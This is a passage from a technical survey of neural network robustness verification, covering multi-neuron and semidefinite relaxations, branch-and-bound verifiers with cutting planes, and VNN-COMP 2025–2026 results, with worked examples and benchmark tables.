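Each inequality bounds one activation, so the relaxation loses dependencies between neurons in the same layer. This loss is clearest when a neuron has only one input, because its hull is then just the triangle. The upper bound on max(0, x) − max(0, x) from the earlier example therefore stays at 1/2.

In the example network, the joint inequality x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁ is stronger than the new bounds on x₅. It implies both x₅ ≤ 1 + x₁ and x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂, since x₆ is at least 0 and at least x₁ − x₂. It also rules out x₅ = x₆ = 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, which the separate hulls allow. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining their inequalities with kPoly's for this reason. The bound on x₇ is still the same here, because both relaxations allow exactly the pairs with x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2.

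A second loss occurs in deeper layers. The formula assumes that a neuron's inputs fill a box, but the outputs of a previous layer rarely do. Suppose the example network has another neuron, r = max(0, x₇ − 2), whose inputs are x₅ and x₆. Each input ranges over [0, 2], but their sum never exceeds 2. The hull over the box must also allow for x₅ = x₆ = 2. The table shows how large r − x₆ can become under different upper bounds on r, when the true maximum is 0:

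| Upper bounds on r | Largest r − x₆ |
|---|---|
| Hull over the box: r ≤ x₅ + x₆ and r ≤ 2x₆ | 1 |
| Triangle for x₇ − 2 on [−2, 2]: r ≤ x₅/2 + x₆ | 1 |
| Both of these | 2/3 |
| Hull over the pairs that occur: r ≤ x₆ | 0 |

The triangle helps here because its interval already accounts for x₇ being at most 4, whereas the box alone would allow values up to 6. De Palma and colleagues warn that a verifier that uses the new inequalities without separate bounds on the pre-activations can get looser results than the triangle gives. Their own solvers use both the inequalities and the separate bounds.

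The last row requires a hull over a region that isn't a box. Anderson and colleagues describe this hull for any bounded region with flat sides, but finding the right inequality then requires solving a separate optimisation problem. They give simple formulas for boxes and for regions in which the inputs form groups that each add up to 1. Such groups occur when a network's inputs encode categories, such as the four possible bases at each position of a DNA sequence.

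## Semidefinite relaxations, which couple all neurons in a layer

A hull over a few neurons, or over one neuron and its inputs, leaves out most pairs of neurons in a wide layer. Semidefinite relaxations link every pair at once by treating the product of any two values in the network as a separate variable. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

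### Products as variables

The method starts from an exact description of the ReLU. A post-activation y equals max(0, x) exactly when

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y(y − x) = 0

The equation holds only if y is 0 or x, and the inequalities then require y to be the larger of the two. Interval bounds can also be written as quadratic constraints, since an input v lies between l and u exactly when (v − l)(v − u) ≤ 0, which expands to v² ≤ (l + u)v − lu.

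Let s be the list containing the number 1, the inputs and the post-activations, and let P be the matrix with entries Pᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of P. For example, x is a weighted sum of earlier values, so xy is a weighted sum of entries of P. The only hard requirement left is that P must be a table of products of a single list. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row. Rank-one matrices do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them usually has rank two.

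The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which means that for any numbers aᵢ, the sum of all the terms aᵢaⱼPᵢⱼ must not be negative. For a true table of products this sum is (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …)², so every true table qualifies. Positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, and a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints on such a matrix is a semidefinite program. The analysis below relies mainly on one consequence of the requirement, which is that the value the matrix gives to the square of a linear expression must be at least the square of the value it gives to the expression itself.

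### Two neurons and one shared entry

Raghunathan and colleagues compare their relaxation with the triangle relaxation on two neurons, x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄), where x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both in [−1, 1]. These two neurons also form the first layer of the example network.

Let c be the off-diagonal entry of P for the product x₁x₂. The entries for x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, so expanding the squares of x₃ and x₄ gives

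x₃² ≤ 2 + 2c and x₄² ≤ 2 − 2c.

The ReLU equation x₅² = x₃x₅ turns (2x₅ − x₃)² = 4x₅² − 4x₃x₅ + x₃² into x₃², and the same works for x₆. Therefore

2x₅ − x₃ ≤ √(2 + 2c) and 2x₆ − x₄ ≤ √(2 − 2c).

Separate triangles limit each left-hand side to 2. In the semidefinite relaxation, the first can reach 2 only if c = 1, and the second is then at most 0. The sum of the two limits is largest at c = 0, so 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. The bound is 4 with the triangles and 2 with the exact joint inequality. The matrix confines (x₃, x₄) to a disc of radius 2, which lies inside the box but contains the diamond of reachable pairs.

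For x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆, the same steps give an upper bound of about 4.14, compared with 5 from the triangles and a true maximum of 4. Getting this bound doesn't require choosing a group of neurons or computing a hull.

### When the triangle is tighter

For a single neuron with x between l and u, the matrix allows

y ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

This curve passes through the ends of the triangle's upper side, (l, 0) and (u, u). If l = −u, it coincides with that side. Otherwise it lies above it between those points: on [−1, 3], the curve allows y up to 0.87 at x = 0, where the triangle allows 0.75. A layer with one neuron has no other neurons to couple, so the triangle is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation there, and usually tighter. Since the triangle's upper side is linear, a verifier can add it to the semidefinite program as a constraint, and later versions of the relaxation include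 it.

With many neurons, though, the semidefinite relaxation can give a much tighter bound than the triangles. Raghunathan and colleagues consider d inputs in [−1, 1] and m hidden neurons with random weights of −1 or 1, and bound the sum of the outputs. The triangle bound is at least md/2, because the triangles allow each neuron to output d/2 at the zero input. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. For 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the triangle bound is at least 5,000, while their argument typically limits the semidefinite bound to about 2,000. The neurons' random weights point in different directions, so no input brings all the neurons near their maximum outputs at once, and the matrix captures part of this.

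### The cost of the matrix

P has one row for every input and neuron, so its size grows with the square of their number. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and 500 hidden neurons already needs more than 1.6 million entries. Standard solvers for semidefinite programs use interior-point methods, which take O(n⁶) time and O(n⁴) memory for n neurons, according to Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. They estimate that 10,000 neurons would take about 10 petabytes of memory.

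The 2018 experiments therefore used small, fully connected digit classifiers. Two had 500 hidden neurons in one layer, and the third had 350 in three layers. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each method could not verify at ε = 0.1, with the attack's success rate as a lower limit:

| Training | Attack | Semidefinite program | Triangle linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on the network's gradient | 15 | 20 | 97 |
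| Against a triangle relaxation | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Adversarial examples, 350 neurons | 9 | 18 | 100 |

The semidefinite bound did better even on the network trained to suit the triangle relaxation. But the 100% in the last row overstates that relaxation's weakness, because both programs took their intervals from interval arithmetic, which is loose in deeper layers. The semidefinite program took an average of 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. The guarantees are now dated, but they were among the first useful ones for an adversarially trained network at this ε.

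### First-order solvers

SDP-FO, the solver that Dathathri and colleagues built, works on the dual problem, so it can stop early and still give a valid bound. For any choice of multipliers, the dual's objective is a quadratic function of the network's N activations. After rescaling every activation to [−1, 1], the list (1, s₁, …, s_N) has a squared length of at most N + 1. The function can therefore never exceed

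constant + (N + 1)/2 · (largest eigenvalue of M),

where M is the matrix that holds the function's linear and quadratic coefficients. Its largest eigenvalue is the largest value of the sum of aᵢaⱼMᵢⱼ over all lists a of length 1. The solver then adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps to lower this bound.

The gradient requires only the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm finds it by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. A GPU can do this without storing M, so memory grows in proportion to N. On a large convolutional network, the Lanczos estimate took 0.2 seconds per step, while an exact calculation took 5 minutes. The solver needs the exact calculation only once, to make the final bound rigorous.

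This raised the feasible size from about 1,000 activations to between 10,000 and 20,000. The table gives the percentage of images verified, with ε = 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Triangle linear program | SDP-FO | Upper limit from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, adversarial training | 26.6 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| Digits, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.4 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
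| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, partly adversarial training | 5.8 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial training | 2.2 | 32.8 | 64.0 |

The first network is the 2018 network with 350 hidden neurons, for which the interior-point solver had verified 82%. The rise to 91% came from tighter intervals for the hidden neurons, which Dathathri and colleagues took from CROWN. The better solver does not explain the rise, since both solvers solve equivalent programs.

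Convolutional networks took up to three hours per image, and the last row shows a gap of 31 percentage points. Preliminary experiments on larger networks gave wider gaps, so linear memory alone did not make the method useful for arbitrarily large networks. Unlike linear programs, semidefinite relaxations can handle quadratic properties. Dathathri and colleagues used this to bound the squared error of a network that generates digit images, for regions roughly 50 times as wide as interval arithmetic could handle.

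### A linear bound from a semidefinite argument

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the coupling between neurons in a layer without the large matrix. The verifier uses ordinary bound propagation with a better constant term in each layer, and is designed for input sets that are Euclidean balls rather than boxes.

Suppose a layer's pre-activations x lie within distance ρ of a point x̂, and the verifier needs a linear lower bound on a weighted sum of the ReLUs:

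Σ cᵢ max(0, xᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢxᵢ + h.

Bound propagation has already chosen the slopes gᵢ, so the task is to find the largest safe h.

1. Write each xᵢ as uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are non-negative and at least one of them is 0. The ReLU's output is then uᵢ, and h may be as large as the minimum of Σ (cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ over the ball.
2. In these variables, the ball is the inequality Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ² − 2x̂ᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)) ≤ ρ² − ‖x̂‖², where ‖ ‖ denotes Euclidean length. Move everything to the left, multiply by λ/2 for some λ > 0, and add the result to the objective. This cannot raise the objective at any point in the ball.
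3. The problem now separates into neurons. If uᵢ is the non-zero part, its terms are (cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ)uᵢ + λuᵢ²/2. If vᵢ is, they are (gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ)vᵢ + λvᵢ²/2.
4. The minimum of at + λt²/2 over t ≥ 0 is 0 if a is positive and −a²/(2λ) otherwise. Neuron i therefore contributes −φᵢ²/(2λ), where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ and 0.

Adding up the contributions gives

h = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

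Chiu and colleagues derive this formula from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation with one 3 × 3 matrix per neuron, small enough to solve by hand. The bound is valid for every positive λ, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient ascent along with the slopes of α-CROWN. This adds one parameter per layer, compared with about n² in a full semidefinite program for a layer of n neurons.

### Why it helps for Euclidean balls

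The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is 28 times the permitted distance. Standard bound propagation uses such boxes to choose its lines, so it accounts for changes far outside the ball. If the ball is centred at zero, the constant term in the standard bound is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the negative slopes. With the best λ, the new constant term is −ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is up to √n times smaller in magnitude. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger constant is valid for these slopes.

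In the example network, let the inputs fill the unit disc instead of the square. The pair (x₃, x₄) then fills a disc of radius √2. Separate triangles on [−√2, √2] give

x₇ ≤ x₃/2 + x₄ + 3√2/2,

which is at most 3.70 on the disc. The new constant is √2 · √(¼ + 1), or 1.58 instead of 2.12. It lowers the bound to 3.16, which is the true maximum.

Each deeper layer needs its own ball. The simplest way to find its radius is to multiply ρ by the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This product quickly becomes too large in ordinary networks. Chiu and colleagues also derive versions for ellipsoids and for the overlap of an ellipsoid with a box, but for their experiments they retrained every network so that its output would change no faster than its input.

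For each network, the table shows the percentage of 200 images verified and the average time. "Norms only" multiplies the spectral norms to bound how far the margin can fall, without relaxing any ReLU.

| Network and radius | ReLUs | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Norms only | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 1.0 | 200 | 1.5 (1 s) | 36 (302 s) | 29 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 54 |
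| Digits, large convolutional, 0.3 | 48,064 | 0 (66 s) | 0 (307 s) | 77 | 79.5 (88 s) | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 24/255 | 2,568 | 24.5 (6 s) | 35.5 (63 s) | 36.5 | 42.5 (10 s) | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 62,464 | 2.5 (47 s) | 5 (289 s) | 47.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 72.5 |

On the last network, which has 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN verified 61 percentage points more than α-CROWN and took about one and a half times as long. Much of the success comes from the training, however. Even the crude product of norms beats branch and bound on that network, and SDP-CROWN verifies only 2.5 points more than the product of norms on the large digit classifier. The retraining also lowers accuracy, and the digit classifiers in the paper reach only 79% to 89.5%.

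The first row shows how much the shortcut loses. A full semidefinite relaxation verified 53% of the images, almost all of those on which the attack failed, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for all the other networks.

### Semidefinite programs in 2026

Work on the full matrix continues with *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026), which reduces the number of programs solved per image. Earlier methods solve one program for each wrong class. The new method adds a 0-or-1 variable for each wrong class and requires these variables to sum to 1, so that a single program can find the most dangerous class. It also uses separate matrices for adjacent pairs of layers and removes most stable neurons.

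The gain depends on the number of classes. On a network for 100 classes, the new method averaged 2,091 seconds per image, while a layer-by-layer method with one program per class took 72,136 seconds on the single image tried. The new method verified 121 images, but the network had classified only 139 of 1,000 correctly, and ε was just 0.001. With ten classes, the results were mixed. On a 9 × 200 classifier for digits, the new method verified 71 of 100 images and the layer-by-layer one 56, but it took 5,054 seconds instead of 906. On a 9 × 100 classifier, the new method was slower and verified 25 images against 41.

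*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens the relaxation itself. It splits pre-activations into non-negative parts, as in the derivation above, and requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. Without these constraints, the semidefinite program for the two neurons above lets x₅ + x₆ reach 2.41, although the true maximum is 2. At that solution, the product (x₅ − x₃)(x₆ − x₄) is −0.21, even though neither factor can be negative. The new constraints exclude that solution and so lower the bound. On small random networks with two inputs, the tightened relaxation was exact in all but two of the cases tested.

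One way to save time is to replace the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, whose value is not a valid lower bound. A second calculation has to prove that the minimum is global. The solver found the global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture, but the proof requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method is not yet faster from start to finish.

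For box-shaped regions, full semidefinite relaxations are competitive mainly on networks with hundreds to a few thousand neurons, where a user can accept minutes or hours per image to get tight bounds without splitting. First-order solvers extend this to perhaps 20,000 neurons, but the gaps grow. For Euclidean balls, SDP-CROWN is competitive at more than 60,000 neurons and takes about a minute per image, if training has kept the spectral norms small.

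## Splitting cases and adding cuts across neurons

A verifier that uses a joint relaxation spends most of its time tightening a single bound. The main alternative, branch and bound, keeps fast single-neuron bounds and spends the time splitting unstable neurons into cases until those bounds are tight enough. Since 2022, several groups have combined the two approaches by extending branch-and-bound verifiers with constraints that link neurons.

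### How a split enters the bound

Fixing the sign of a pre-activation makes that neuron linear. It also limits the case to the inputs that produce this sign, which can restrict the values of every other neuron. A linear programming solver includes this restriction as one more inequality. Early verifiers based on bound propagation ignored the restriction, so their bounds were looser and they often failed to detect that a case contained no inputs.

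*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the restriction without a solver. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on an expression in the case x ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βx is never negative in this case, so the verifier can add it to the expression, and any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the expression. The sum is still linear in the pre-activations, so the verifier continues substituting as before. In the case x ≥ 0, it adds βx instead.

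In the example network, where x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, suppose the verifier has to bound x₅ − x₂ from above in the case x₄ ≤ 0. The upper line for x₅ gives

x₅ − x₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 − x₂ = 1 + x₄/2.

Over the whole input box, the right-hand side can reach 2, but only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. That input is outside the case because x₄ = 2 there. Adding −βx₄ changes the right-hand side to 1 + (1/2 − β)x₄. With β = 1/2, the bound is 1, which is the true maximum.

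β-CROWN tunes the multipliers β by gradient steps, together with the slopes α of the lower lines. With fixed intervals, the best choice of both gives the same bound as a linear program that contains the triangles and all the split constraints. If that program has no solution, the multipliers can push the bound past any threshold, and the verifier can discard the case. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the optimal bound is exact, so the method is complete.

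(Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two pre-activations, noting that older methods bound x₁ + x₂ by [−2, 2] and cannot use x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. In fact this constraint does not narrow that interval, because both ends satisfy it.)

### Thousands of cases at once

All cases use the same weight matrices and the same sequence of operations. They differ only in the neurons' intervals, slopes, fixed signs and multipliers. A GPU can therefore process thousands of cases together in the same matrix products, as long as they fit in its memory.

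On a set of CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. A user can stop the search early, because the weakest bound among the remaining cases is valid for the whole problem. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN, stopped early, verified more images than the semidefinite solver SDP-FO in about a thousandth of the time. These comparisons date from 2021, but the method is still at the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

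Parallel hardware does not change the exponential worst case. Each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so hardware that processes 4,096 cases in the time of one gains only 12 levels. If a problem needed 40 levels of splits on every branch, it would still take about 268 million batches of that size.

The order in which a verifier examines the cases matters mainly when the property is false, because a true property needs a proof for every case whatever the order. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by the number of splits so far and how negative the bound is. On 690 problems, their method was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers for digits and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10, with the largest gains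 on false properties.

### Joint constraints in every case

Each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so a bound that takes 32 times as long to compute per case still reduces total running time if it saves more than five levels.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, argue that tighter bounds are most valuable for large networks not trained to be easy to verify, because these have so many unstable neurons that fixing one as active or inactive changes little. Their verifier, MN-BaB, uses the joint constraints that PRIMA computes for small groups of neurons in every case that splitting creates.

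PRIMA passed these constraints to a linear programming solver. MN-BaB instead gives each one a multiplier γ, which works like β. In the example network, the joint inequality 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2 means that

γ(2 + x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅ − 2x₆)

is never negative for γ ≥ 0, so the verifier can add it to x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆ before substituting the upper lines. For γ between 0 and 1/2, the resulting upper bound is 5 − 2γ. At γ = 0 this is the single-neuron bound of 5, and at γ = 1/2 it is the true maximum of 4. At each ReLU layer, MN-BaB adds the joint constraints, replaces the activations with their lines and then adds the split constraints. It tunes α, β and γ together on a GPU.

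MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which neuron to split. A large γ means that the bound depends heavily on the corresponding joint constraint, so MN-BaB scores each neuron by adding up its coefficients in these constraints, each weighted by the constraint's multiplier. It then divides the score by the time the split is expected to take. Splitting a neuron in a later layer takes less time because the intervals in earlier layers stay the same.

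The table shows the percentage of images verified and the average time. The first column of results is for PRIMA combined with a partial integer-programming description of the network.

| Network and ε | PRIMA with integer programming | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional, 0.12 | 73.2 (38 s) | 71.6 (46 s) | 70.3 (26 s) | 73.2 |
| Digits, largest convolutional, 0.18 | 0.5 (142 s) | – | 17.6 (91 s) | 37.3 |
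| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 2/255 | 48.2 (128 s) | 50.3 (55 s) | 51.5 (37 s) | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual A, 1/255 | 45 (115 s) | 52 (263 s) | 55 (171 s) | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, residual B, 1/255 | 66 (49 s) | 67 (106 s) | 67 (38 s) | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper residual, 1/255 | 11 (363 s) | 18 (497 s) | 23 (371 s) | 70 |

On the small digit classifier, integer programming settled every image and MN-BaB did slightly worse than β-CROWN. MN-BaB did best on the harder networks, but the improvement was modest. The abstract's gain of "up to 28%" is the rise from 18 to 23 images out of 100 on the deeper residual network, where 47 other images might also have been robust. (These results are from 2022, and later verifiers are stronger.)

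An experiment on residual network A separates the effect of the joint constraints from that of the splitting rule. Without splitting, the constraints raised the number of verified images from 30 to 39, but increased the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. With splitting under a standard rule, they raised the number from 42 to 47 and reduced the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. Adding the new splitting rule and the cost adjustment raised the number to 55 and reduced the average time to 171 seconds.

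The joint constraints reduced the number of cases needed for the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, or about seven to ten levels of splitting. Much of this benefit did not increase the number of verified images, because many problems were still too hard even with a thousandth of the cases. On residual network B, which has the same architecture but stronger regularisation, the constraints raised the number of verified images only from 61 to 63 under the standard rule.

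### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

PRIMA's constraints involve a few neurons in one layer. General integer-programming solvers use a wider range of cuts, which can link neurons anywhere in the network. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that such a solver could quickly solve some problems on which the leading verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without splitting. They attributed this to the solver's cuts.

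In the exact description, each ReLU has a phase variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero. Many strong cuts rely on these variables being whole numbers. For example, if the other constraints imply that a₃ + a₄ ≤ 1.5, then a₃ + a₄ ≤ 1, because the sum must be a whole number.

Ordinary bound propagation cannot use such a cut, because phase variables do not appear in the triangle. The triangle's upper side is the only weighted average of the exact inequalities y ≤ ua and y ≤ x − l(1 − a) in which the phase variable a cancels out. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps a in the calculation and gives each cut a multiplier. The verifier can then choose other weighted averages, which leave a term in a, and use the cut to bound that term. A cut may combine pre-activations, post-activations and phase variables from any layers.

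The verifier finds the cuts by running an integer-programming solver on the CPU, with the solver's own case splitting turned off. Meanwhile, a GPU splits cases and computes their bounds using the cuts found so far. The solver often can't verify a large network by itself, but it can find useful cuts quickly.

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in oval20, a standard benchmark, and took less than 5 seconds per problem on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition. It also outperformed verifiers that used joint constraints within a layer.

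### Cuts from refuted cases

BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues introduced in 2024, derives its cuts from the search. When a verifier proves the property in one case, no counterexample can have that combination of signs. BICCOS expresses this as an inequality over the phase variables.

Suppose the property to prove for the example network is x₇ < 4.5. Separate triangles give only x₇ ≤ 5. In the case where both neurons are active, x₇ = x₃ + 2x₄ = 3x₁ − x₂, which is at most 4, so the property holds there. Any counterexample must therefore have at least one inactive neuron:

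a₃ + a₄ ≤ 1.

The exact description also contains x₅ ≤ 2a₃ and x₆ ≤ 2a₄. Adding these gives x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2, and so

x₇ = (x₅ + x₆) + x₆ ≤ 2 + 2 = 4.

The cut from one refuted case is enough to prove the property in the other three cases without examining them.

Unlike the earlier cuts, this one removes values that the network produces. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons are active and a₃ + a₄ = 2. Removing this point is safe because x₇ is only 3 there, so it is not a counterexample, and the cut only has to hold for every possible counterexample.

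In general, let P be the neurons that are active in a refuted case and N those that are inactive. The cut is

(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over N) ≤ (number of neurons in P) − 1.

The left-hand side equals the number of neurons in P only for the refuted combination, where the variables are 1 for all neurons in P and 0 for all neurons in N. Changing any sign in that combination reduces the left-hand side by at least 1. The neurons can be in different layers because the derivation uses only their signs.

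A cut in this form adds nothing to the other cases in the same search tree. Each of them differs from the refuted case in the sign of at least one neuron that both have fixed, so it already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS strengthens the cut by leaving out neurons that the proof did not need. In the example, the bound x₇ ≤ 4 holds whenever x₃ ≥ 0, even with a triangle for the other neuron. The cut can therefore be a₃ ≤ 0, which forces the first neuron to be inactive in every remaining case. A cut can also help in a second search tree that splits the neurons in a different order.

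NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, does something similar without linear inequalities. It uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas, to record failed combinations so that the search does not repeat them. Both approaches have to refute some cases before they can learn from them, so they cannot improve the initial bounds. Shmuel and Katz give this as a reason to compute a few joint constraints before any splitting.

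### Shrinking the input region

Splits and cuts usually improve only the bound on the output. In principle, β-CROWN can also tighten the interval of every hidden neuron in each case, but this takes much more computation because hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers therefore compute these intervals once at the start and keep them fixed. As the search goes deeper, the triangles built from these intervals become looser than they need to be.

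Clip-and-Verify updates the intervals using linear constraints that bound propagation has already produced. The simplest version, relaxed clipping, first shrinks the input box. For the property x₇ < 4.5, substitution gives the upper bound

x₇ ≤ 3 + 3x₁/2 − x₂/2,

so a counterexample must satisfy 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ must be at least 2/3. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ can't be positive. The verifier has to search only the box where x₁ lies in [2/3, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 0], which has a twelfth of the original area.

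In this box, x₄ lies between 2/3 and 2, so its neuron is stable and x₆ = x₄. The other pre-activation lies between −1/3 and 1, and its triangle gives x₅ ≤ (3x₃ + 1)/4. Substituting again yields

x₇ ≤ (3x₃ + 1)/4 + 2x₄ = 1/4 + 11x₁/4 − 5x₂/4 ≤ 4.25.

This proves the property without splits or joint inequalities. The single-neuron limit of 5 applies to the original input box, so this result does not contradict it.

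If a case requires a hidden pre-activation to be negative, the pre-activation's linear lower bound in terms of the inputs must be negative too, which can narrow the input ranges. The verifier can then insert the new ranges into the linear bounds it has stored instead of repeating the whole substitution. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this shortcut took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full update.

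The second version, complete clipping, keeps the constraints themselves instead of enclosing the remaining inputs in a box. With a single constraint, finding a neuron's range is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, which the verifier can solve exactly by sorting the inputs by how much each changes the neuron's bound per unit of the constraint. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

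Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer cases on some benchmarks, equivalent to between four and five fewer levels of splitting. The α,β-CROWN team used the method in the 2025 competition. The team reports that clipping can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

### The verification competition in 2026

In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the organisers run all tools on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. It also won in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give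 these results for the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck was new, and its team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software. NeuralSAT lost points for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, which the rules penalize heavily. α,β-CROWN had one such answer.

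SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that shows how far single-neuron bounds go without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, computes CROWN's bounds, tunes the slopes with α-CROWN and then gives up. It found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. The next table compares proofs on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
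|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 54 | 139 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 418 |
| Malware classification | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 120 | 121 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 0 | 127 | 125 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 0 | 139 | 139 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | – | 123 | 111 |
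| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | – | 18 | 16 |

Splitting and cuts added only one proof on the malware classifiers. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet make splitting and cuts look more useful than they are, because the organisers of these benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove, and because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. On transformers about 2,000 times smaller, it left 77 of 200 problems undecided with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. ACT, a low-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark also excludes problems with known counterexamples,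 so it is poor at exposing false proofs.

Another benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas written as ReLU networks, much like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 problems, which have up to 100 variables. These formulas are evidently too small to trigger the exponential worst case.

Image classifiers with certified training are harder to verify, even though their training makes them easier to bound. Before the competition, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. For a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it failed on 14%. A competition benchmark used 60 problems selected from these networks, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved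 27 properties and found 11 counterexamples.

### Do current tools work neuron by neuron?

Most of the 13 tools entered in 2026 use single-neuron relaxations, according to their teams' descriptions. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, Bright and SuperSimple bound each activation with tuned lines. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, as DeepZ does, while NNV, n2v and nnenum use star sets, which can represent the triangle relaxation. Agate uses interval arithmetic. No team mentions semidefinite relaxations, PRIMA's hulls or hulls over a neuron's inputs.

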